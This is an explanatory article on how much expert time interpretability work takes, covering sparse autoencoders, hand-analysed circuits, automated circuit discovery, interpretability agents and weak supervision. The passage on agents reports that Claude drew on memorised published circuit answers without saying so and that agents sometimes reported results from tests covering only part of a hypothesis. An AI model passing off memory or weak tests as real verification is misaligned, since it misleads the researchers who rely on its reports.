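# Scaling Human Oversight of Neural Networks: Explaining Large Models with Less Expert Time

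## What explaining a network involves and where people's time goes

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its developers design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns from it, and they usually cannot explain how a trained network reaches its answers. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, often by studying one part of the network at a time to work out what it does.

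Explaining a network by hand takes experts a long time, and large models have far too many parts for this approach. So researchers have looked for ways to automate more of the work while people check the results. How much time this can save depends on which tasks people do now and how long each one takes.

### Units, activations and explanations

A unit is any part of a network that gets its own explanation. The simplest unit is a neuron, which outputs one number, called its activation, for each input. In networks that process images, researchers often explain channels instead. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image.

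Suppose a unit in a language model activates strongly on the words "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and has zero activation on nearly all other text. The passages that contain those words are the unit's activating examples. A person reads them, looks for what they have in common and writes down "mathematical terms" as the explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give this example alongside a unit that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", where the common pattern is misspelling rather than topic.

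Real units are often less tidy. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) shows one that activates in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A language model explained it in a full sentence about prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change.

Single neurons are often even harder to explain, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is that the network represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, which lets it represent more concepts than it has neurons.

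A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activations at one point in the model, **x**, and rewrites it as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each *i* stands for a feature. The number *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the feature's activation on this input, **d**ᵢ is the fixed pattern of neuron activations that the feature contributes, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt **x** and the total feature activation. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero, so typically fewer than 1% of features are active on any one input. There are usually many more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

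Features are now a common unit of explanation, but they do not capture everything in the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, so even correct explanations of all 16 million features would have left much of GPT-4 unexplained.

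### The four jobs that people do

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. Training an SAE completes the first step with little human attention. In the other two steps, people spend their time on four different jobs.

One task is proposing an explanation, as in the mathematics example. The result depends on which activating examples the reader sees. Bricken and colleagues point out that many neurons seem to respond to one thing if the reader looks only at the strongest activations, but turn out to respond to several when the reader also looks at weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues found a similar trade-off when a language model read the examples. The strongest examples alone gave concise explanations that missed part of what the feature responds to, while examples spread evenly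 over the whole range of activations sometimes gave explanations too broad to be informative. Some features can't be explained this way at all. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but whose activating inputs have no simple description.

A second job is labelling inputs. Some methods start from a list of concepts and search for units that match them. These methods need concept labels, which record whether a concept is present in an input. In network dissection, for instance, researchers compare each neuron's activations with a large set of images in which people have already marked objects, textures and so on. People must do this labelling before any explaining can start, and the method cannot find a concept that nobody labelled.

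The third job is judging whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it matches how the unit behaves, including on inputs not used to write it. Bricken and colleagues had one author do this without knowing whether each item was a neuron or a feature. The author divided each unit's activations into intervals from weak to strong and scored them on a rubric covering confidence, consistency with the examples, consistency with the unit's effect on the output, and specificity. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the author could not form a hypothesis. The median feature interval scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Bricken and colleagues call the procedure "labor intensive", and it covered only 162 features and neurons.

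Such judgements can be wrong in both directions. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters looked at each feature's 20 strongest activating examples and its approximate effect on the output. The paper warns that raters may be overconfident about a feature that mixes several things, and may miss abstract features that are hard to spot from examples.

The last job is deciding what to inspect, which is easy to overlook because researchers often just draw a random sample. That works for estimating an average but is a poor way to find faults, and Kim and colleagues note that users of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, get little guidance on which of its thousands of features to open. The problem grows when a fault is visible only by comparing two features, for instance when they split one concept arbitrarily, because an SAE with 16,384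 features contains about 134 million pairs.

These jobs need different amounts of expertise. Labelling an image may need none, while judging whether an explanation is faithful can need a good deal. A method that removes one job may leave the others unchanged or add to them. For example, a machine that proposes explanations faster gives people more explanations to judge.

### How large the task is

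Kim and colleagues report that an SAE usually has 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which people manually check around a hundred. Published studies match this fairly well. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had five raters score 150 features from one language model and seven raters score 192 from another. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) collected more ratings, 405 in total, by having five raters each score one feature from each of 81 SAEs.

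More recent checks are no larger, but their purpose has partly shifted from measuring the features to testing whether a language model can be trusted to measure them. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares an automated score with two researchers' ratings of 40 features. The score agreed with one researcher on 38 features and with the other on 37 about whether the explanation was plausible enough to pass. In *C2R* (2026), three annotators repeated a language model's work on 30 features, and the paper reports a match rate of 97.3% and a correlation of 0.74 between human and machine scores. Good agreement on 30 or 40 features is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about rare kinds of error.

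SAEs have meanwhile become much wider. *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes a series of SAEs trained on a single layer, ranging from about 16,400 to 524,000 features. A comparison in *Llama Scope* (2024) lists an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

One person would need about 218 hours to read all 16,384 features in one layer, assuming 0.8 minutes per feature. That rate is about the average time three experts took per label in 2026.

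| Features in the SAE | Hours at 0.8 minutes each | Full-time work for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 218 | about 5½ weeks |
| 262,144 | 3,495 | about 1¾ years |
| 524,288 | 6,991 | about 3½ years |
| 16 million | 213,000 | about 107 years |
| 34 million | 453,000 | about 227 years |

*Full-time work means 40 hours a week, or 2,000 hours a year.*

The smallest of these is feasible for a determined team, but it covers only one layer, and both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope provide SAEs for every layer of their models. The rate of 0.8 minutes is also optimistic, because those experts were given machine-written explanations and chose between a few categories. That is roughly how long it takes to check an explanation. Writing one from scratch would presumably take longer, and testing it properly would take longer still.

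Machines can already propose explanations very cheaply. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline could write explanations for a million features for $200. One person would need more than 13,000 hours to check them at the same 0.8 minutes each.

Sampling solves part of this problem. Checking a random sample of a hundred features is enough to estimate what share of the explanations are correct, to within about ten percentage points. But it doesn't show which of the remaining 16,284 explanations are wrong, and anyone who wants to rely on a particular feature needs to know whether its explanation is right.

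### Screening instead of generating

The best-known argument for changing how people spend this time comes from *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, online 2022, published 2023), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks that predates most work on SAEs. It notes that many explanations from the leading techniques depended on human experimentation and creativity, and that experts in some cases spent many hours of meticulous work explaining networks, or parts of networks, that perform very simple tasks. The survey argues that human involvement has to become efficient if the aim is to understand large systems thoroughly, and recommends that people ideally be used for "screening interpretations instead of generating them".

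Screening here means accepting, rejecting or correcting explanations that a machine has produced. It hands the job of proposing to the machine and leaves the judging with people. On the arithmetic above, that is not enough by itself, since screening every feature in a large SAE would take one reader years. The survey, however, also names four aids that could reduce the need for people further:

- Active learning lets an algorithm choose which items a person should label next, for example the ones a partly trained model is least sure about. The person labels a small number of useful items, and the model uses them to label the rest.
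- Weak supervision builds labels from many cheap, error-prone sources, such as keyword rules, so that nobody has to label each item by hand. A statistical procedure looks at where the sources agree and disagree and combines them into one estimated label per item.
- A proxy model trained on human-labelled data learns to give the answer that a person would have given. Researchers then use it in the person's place, so the human effort goes into the training examples and not into every new case.
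- Statistical analysis of proxies starts from a quantity that a computer can measure and that ought to track human judgement, such as how consistently a group of neurons responds to one kind of image. Researchers calculate it for many units and compare the results with a baseline, such as groups of neurons picked at random, to see whether they differ from chance.

The survey lists these aids in a single sentence, with example papers but no estimate of how many hours each would save. The papers it cites for active learning and weak supervision are about labelling data in general, not explaining networks. It also suggests collecting more datasets with rich labels, which would take a lot of human work at the start. The proposal is therefore plausible, but it needs experiments to support it.

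There is also a limit to how much of this work people can leave to automation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated interpretability is based on the assumption that manual analysis is the bottleneck. The paper accepts that automation scales better, but says that a language model can repeat a systematic error across every feature it explains, and that people bring domain knowledge and scepticism that automated systems lack or handle poorly. One of its safeguards is for experts to review a random fraction of the explanations, such as 5%. At 0.8 minutes each, reviewing 5% of 16,384 features would take about 11 hours, and 5% of 262,144 would take about 175 hours.

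What reviewers do in those hours matters as much as the number of hours. Räuker and colleagues warn that researchers often mistake the hypotheses that interpretability techniques produce for conclusions. A person who looks at a picture and decides that a neuron looks like a detector for some object has only restated the hypothesis. A better approach is to test a prediction, for instance that the neuron activates more reliably on inputs with the object than on inputs without it. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of data used in the test.

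Bricken and colleagues carried out such a test on a feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script. They wrote a formula that scores how likely a piece of text is to be in Arabic script, and compared the score with the feature's activation. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature was active. The share was 98% among the strongest activations and only 25% among the weakest. The feature was also inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different feature was active instead. "Arabic script" is therefore a good explanation of the strong activations but a doubtful one for the weak ones, which a reader who saw only the top examples would not have noticed. Bricken and colleagues had picked this feature partly because a script is easy to define by its characters. They say a simple formula of this kind would be hard to write for most features, such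 as one for text about fantasy games.

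## Circuits explained by hand, and which steps machines now do

An explanation of a single unit leaves out how the network computes the unit's activation and what later layers do with it. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. Explaining a circuit by hand is the kind of slow expert work that Räuker and colleagues wanted to automate.

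### Curve detectors in an image model

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of its neurons that seemed to respond to curves, each at a different angle. They write that they understood the basics at first glance. They spent most of their effort checking whether that impression was right.

The researchers began with feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image to maximise a neuron's activation. Every run produced curves. But such extreme images may not show how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs, and many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks. To rule out the possibility that the neuron detected clocks, they traced its activation back through the previous layer and found that the curves in the photographs caused it.

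Cammarata then hand-labelled more than 800 images as a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve or unrelated, without seeing the neuron's activations. The labels matched the activations well, but the neuron was also active on some images he had marked as unrelated, many of which turned out to contain faint curves. After hundreds of images he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there, so in these cases the neuron was probably more reliable than his labels.

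Photographs don't come with measurements of their curves, so the team also drew thousands of artificial curves, varying the angle, radius and colour. They tested sharp corners too, to check whether the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), they worked out from the network's weights how earlier line and edge detectors combine into curve detectors. They then used the same ideas to set the weights of a new network by hand, and its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did.

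Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but they spent months. They argue that explanations don't normally take this long, because a quick look usually shows a neuron's main function. That may be true, but a quick look can't rule out other functions. Years of work on InceptionV1's early layers also left gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to these layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

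### Modular addition in a small transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer, the network design behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which is 126 in ordinary addition and 126 − 113 = 13 modulo 113.

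The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on all other sums. After a long plateau, it suddenly learned to answer those too, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned.

They found that it turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle and combines two numbers with a standard identity from trigonometry:

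$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is exactly 1 for the correct answer. A single frequency would not separate the answers well. With *k* = 1, for example, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several frequencies, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

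To test this account, the researchers ran separate tests in which they removed either the few key frequencies or all the others from the network's calculation. The error in both tests changed steadily during the plateau, so the circuit was forming well before the network's answers improved.

A computer can quickly calculate these two measures for any stage of training, but only because people had already worked out the mechanism. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. The method also doesn't carry over easily to other problems. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, points out that Fourier transforms, the tool for splitting a signal into frequencies, are specific to modular addition. The explanation may not even fit another network trained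 on the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later work in which transformers learned either this "Clock" algorithm or a different one called "Pizza".

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it does this. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

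The researchers concentrated on attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9. At each word, a head forms a query and compares it with a key at every earlier word. The matches determine the share of information it takes from each earlier word, called its attention to that word.

The researchers first built a dataset by writing 15 sentence templates and filling them with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated name. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

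They then looked for the heads responsible, using a method they call path patching:

1. Run the model on a sentence from the dataset and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a version with three unrelated names, which has no correct answer.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace what one head sends directly to a chosen part of the model with what it sent in the second run.
4. See how much the logit difference changes.

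A large fall means the head was supplying useful information to that part of the model. The researchers started at the output and worked backwards.

Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large fall. These heads paid most attention to the correct name, so the researchers guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed a thousand names through each head's weights and counted how often the same name was among the five with the highest scores. It was more than 95% of the time for these three heads, which they called name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the score of the name they attended to.

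The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Without their information, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The researchers suspected that the four heads passed on which name was repeated and where it first appeared. They built sentences in which one of these signals was right and the other reversed, and found that both mattered but position mattered more.

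Another round of patching revealed heads that detect the repetition. Some attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Induction heads rely on other heads that record, at each word, which word came before.

Wang and colleagues checked this seemingly complete account by disabling all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backups, although only four closely resembled the name movers.

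| Type of head | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Records which word came before |
| Duplicate token and induction | 7 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are disabled |

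*The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, here "John".*

The finished circuit has 26 heads. To test it, the researchers ran it on its own by replacing the output of every other head with an average taken from sentences with unrelated names. Write *M* for the whole model, *C* for the circuit and *F* for the average logit difference. They set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
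- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should still match after the same heads are missing from both. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small.
- **Minimality:** every head should matter. For each head *v* there should be some set *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* makes a clear difference to *F*.

The completeness test is meant to catch backup circuits. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task and a researcher finds only one. That circuit does the task well on its own, so it passes the first test. But if the researcher disables it, the model can still do the task using the other circuit, which shows that the explanation was incomplete.

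On the faithfulness test, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it reproduced 87% of the effect. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed only about 1%. Completeness was harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Tests on random subsets and on whole types of head gave good results. But an algorithm that built up *K* one head at a time to maximize the mismatch found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The researchers could not say what most of these sets had in common.

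They also compared the circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did. A researcher who tested only faithfulness would have chosen the simpler circuit, even though it was clearly less complete.

The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and did not work out what the layers between the attention heads contribute.

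### Hours per prompt in circuit tracing

More recent tools draft the circuit automatically, which makes it easier to see how much work is left for people. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic uses on its Claude models. The method starts with a replacement model, in which sparse features like those of an SAE stand in for the original neurons. For a given prompt, a program then calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are contributions.

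The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The program removes the least important parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain.

People do most of the rest. They label features by reading examples that activate them, and they group features with similar roles. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. They also had a system that labeled features automatically, but found human labels generally more reliable. Finally, people test the explanation by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model.

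Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, show how this works for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, though they also found that the model uses a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside it.

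Anthropic estimated that understanding one such circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each satisfying account takes about 12 hours. Even those accounts cover only a small fraction of what the model does with the prompt.

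Some failures come from the method itself, and more hours of reading would not fix them. The graphs take the model's attention as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word and not another. For a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model chose B because B was marked as the correct answer, but not how the model determined that B was correct. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that lets anyone generate these graphs for several openly available models, but a person still has to interpret them.

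### Why the work is hard to delegate

The researchers in these studies had no list of categories or rules for applying them, as paid image labelers do, and their first guess was often wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. They found that features for "rabbit" were active before the line began, and that suppressing them changed the ending. They had expected Claude to pick a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. A worker who only had to confirm or reject that hypothesis would have rejected it and stopped there. Known types of component can also mislead people. Induction heads mainly supply a position in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, although earlier research had found that they continue repeated text.

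It is also hard to tell when the work is finished. Cammarata and colleagues kept finding new things to test for months and concluded that a complete investigation of ten neurons would fill a book. Wang and colleagues could reasonably have stopped before disabling the name movers, but they would have missed eight heads. In their hardest test, they still found gaps they could not explain.

Most of the experiments were also specific to one problem:

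| Step | Curve detectors | Modular addition | Indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to explain | Ten neurons | All sums modulo 113 | One kind of sentence |
| Find the parts involved | Trace activations to the previous layer | Find the key frequencies | Patch paths backwards from the output |
| Propose what they do | Each neuron detects curves at one angle | The network adds angles | Heads discard the repeated name |
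| Design a test | Draw curves and corners; label photographs | Delete some of the frequencies | Test copying; reverse one signal |
| Check the whole account | Rebuild the neurons by hand | Follow the circuit through training | Disable sets of heads |

Knowing how to draw test curves would not help someone study the other two problems. All three problems are also unusually tidy. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations in the field come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The second step in the table is the most repetitive, at least for language models, and researchers automated it first.

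### Automatic circuit discovery

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that several teams had followed much the same routine. The teams chose a behaviour, a dataset and a measure of success, and decided how finely to divide the network, for instance into heads or single neurons. Then they ran a long series of patching experiments to remove the parts that the behaviour didn't need. Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm, ACDC, to automate this last step.

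ACDC treats the model as a graph *G* whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. It needs a set of prompts that show the behaviour and a corrupted set that does not. It then works as follows:

1. Start with a circuit *H* that contains every edge in *G*.
2. Go to the output node and pick one edge that leads into it. Replace what the edge carries with what it would carry on a corrupted prompt.
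3. Measure how much further the circuit's predictions are now from those of the full model.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. Do the same for the other edges into that node, then move back through the network until no nodes are left.

The distance in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. ACDC deletes an edge *e* if

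$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \text{ without } e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

A person has to choose the threshold τ. Raising it makes the circuit smaller and easier to understand, but may remove important parts. The threshold limits only the damage from each deletion, so thousands of small losses can add up.

One test case for ACDC was a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. GPT-2 small uses this circuit to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

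Other results depended heavily on the settings. On the indirect object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it measured the logit difference, because removing heads that hurt performance looks like an improvement. With the divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. On two tiny models with a known structure, it did perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but badly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts. These comparisons also assume that the hand-made circuits are right, but Conmy and colleagues warn that those circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

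ACDC outputs a diagram without an explanation. The diagram can show that head 9.9 matters for the indirect object task, but not that the head copies names. People must still choose the behaviour, prepare both sets of prompts, set the threshold and work out what each component does. Newer methods find the edges faster by estimating their importance instead of testing each one, but people still have to do the same work.

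### Agents that explain circuits

In 2026 two groups used AI agents to try to automate the explaining as well. An agent here is a language model that can run experiments, read the results and decide what to do next. Both groups gave their agents the list of components in the circuit, so the agents only had to explain what the components do.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, the agent gets 20 example prompts and a few standard tools, including one for patching and one that shows where a head attends. In each round it interprets the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It can also write its own prompts. It stops when it is ready to commit to an answer. On average it used 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then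 groups components with similar functions.

The researchers ran the agent on six circuits from published studies, including the one in GPT-2 small, and had another language model, GPT-5, compare its answers with the published ones. The agent did fairly well but usually did not fully match the experts. A much simpler system, which gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one go, did about as well. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the comparison could not detect what they added.

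Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the comparison, including that the published answers can be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had described head 2.6 of another model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous word, but the agent's explanation differed. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases.

Memory is a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it any data, it listed specific heads and their functions, including the name movers. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task. To see how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled results into the real ones. Performance barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. The system was therefore using the evidence to some extent,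 but we can't tell from this test how much its memory helped when the evidence was good. For another circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm similar to the published one without running any experiments.

The group also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The test measures that change for every pair of heads and scores a grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads in the same group are interchangeable. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The test checks only the grouping, so it would not catch an agent that groups the name movers correctly but describes them wrongly.

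*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memory problem by using circuits that nobody had written about. The circuits came from 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so the correct explanation of each of the 163 components was known from the program. The paper's agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it by changing the component's activations. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

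| Language model used | Correct type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct overall task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because there were only five types of role and an agent that always chose the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The written descriptions were much weaker. The circuits were also very small, averaging about two components, compared with 26 heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

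In a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from the three strongest models nearly always followed from what the agent had observed, but the testing was less reliable. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis. Coding errors will probably become rarer as models improve. Weak tests are harder to notice because the code still runs and the agent reports a result.

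A correct answer doesn't show that the agent tested its explanation, either. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same language model. But it changed the network's activations to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in 4 it guessed from the examples without loading the network.

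The researchers also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers. Human raters judged 8 of Claude's descriptions correct and 2 partly correct. GPT-5.4 got 6 correct and 3 partly correct. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small networks, got 1 correct and 7 wrong, often because it assumed that a component whose activations matched the answer helped produce it. Good results on small artificial networks are therefore a poor guide to which agent to trust on a naturally trained one. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants to researchers for now, and keeping failed or unfinished experiments visible for a person to review.

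## Weak supervision: people approve labelling rules instead of labelling examples

Methods that search for units matching a known concept need concept labels, which people usually make by hand. Weak supervision aims to reduce this work. A person writes or approves rough labelling rules, and a program applies them to as many inputs as needed.

### Network Dissection and its hand-labelled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind for image models. They compared each unit with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps, using Broden, a dataset they assembled by merging five earlier collections of labelled images. In most of the images, people had outlined the objects, parts or materials by hand, so the labels show where each concept appears. A program added the colour labels.

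For a unit *k* and a concept *c*, the method works like this:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each location.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations in the whole dataset.
3. In each image *x*, mark the area where the activation is above the threshold. Call this area *M*ₖ(*x*).
4. Compare it with *L*_c(*x*), the area that people labelled with the concept.

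The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people labelled 3,000 pixels as "lamp", and 500 pixels are in both areas. The IoU is 500 / 3,500, or 0.14. Bau and colleagues named each unit after its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04. Even a good match can score low, because a unit marks only 0.5% of locations. If a concept fills 10% of the dataset, a unit whose marked locations all fall within that concept can score only about 0.05.

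To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters 15 images per unit with the most active areas highlighted. They included only units that people had already described. In the last of the five layers they tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

If a unit responds to something outside Broden, it gets a low score or a misleading name. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". To add a concept, someone has to outline it in a large set of images.

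Labelling images by hand is slow. Broden contains more than 60,000 images, according to *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019). One of its sources is ADE20K, which Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016). A single expert annotator outlined about 25,000 images with an average of 19.5 objects each, or nearly half a million in total. *KITTI-360* (2021) reports that labelling one street photograph takes 1.5 hours at pixel accuracy and 7 minutes with rough outlines. At those rates, ADE20K would have taken between about 2,900 and 38,000 hours.

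The labels are not fully reliable either. When the annotator relabelled 61 of the images six months later, only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. Differences in outlines, differences in naming and missed objects contributed roughly equally. Adela Barriuso, who co-wrote the ADE20K paper, had earlier labelled more than 250,000 objects for another dataset while running a clothing shop in Mallorca. She writes in *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012) that she generally skipped pictures that looked too difficult, and that she could not label some laboratory equipment because she did not know what it was. Datasets made this way will tend to lack concepts that need specialist knowledge.

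### Combining rules that are often wrong

*Data Programming* (2016) described a way to label data with rules instead of labelling each example by hand. Each rule is usually a short program that takes an input and outputs yes, no or abstain. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger et al., 2020) gives the example of a rule that labels an online post as being about space if it contains the word "launch". The rule is right about 70% of the time.

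Letting rules abstain allows people to use evidence that supports only one label. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an analyst searching television footage for interviews with the US senator Bernie Sanders. His name in the captions is a strong sign of an interview. Its absence is only weak evidence against one, because people rarely repeat his name once the interview is under way. The rule should therefore vote yes when the name appears and abstain when it does not.

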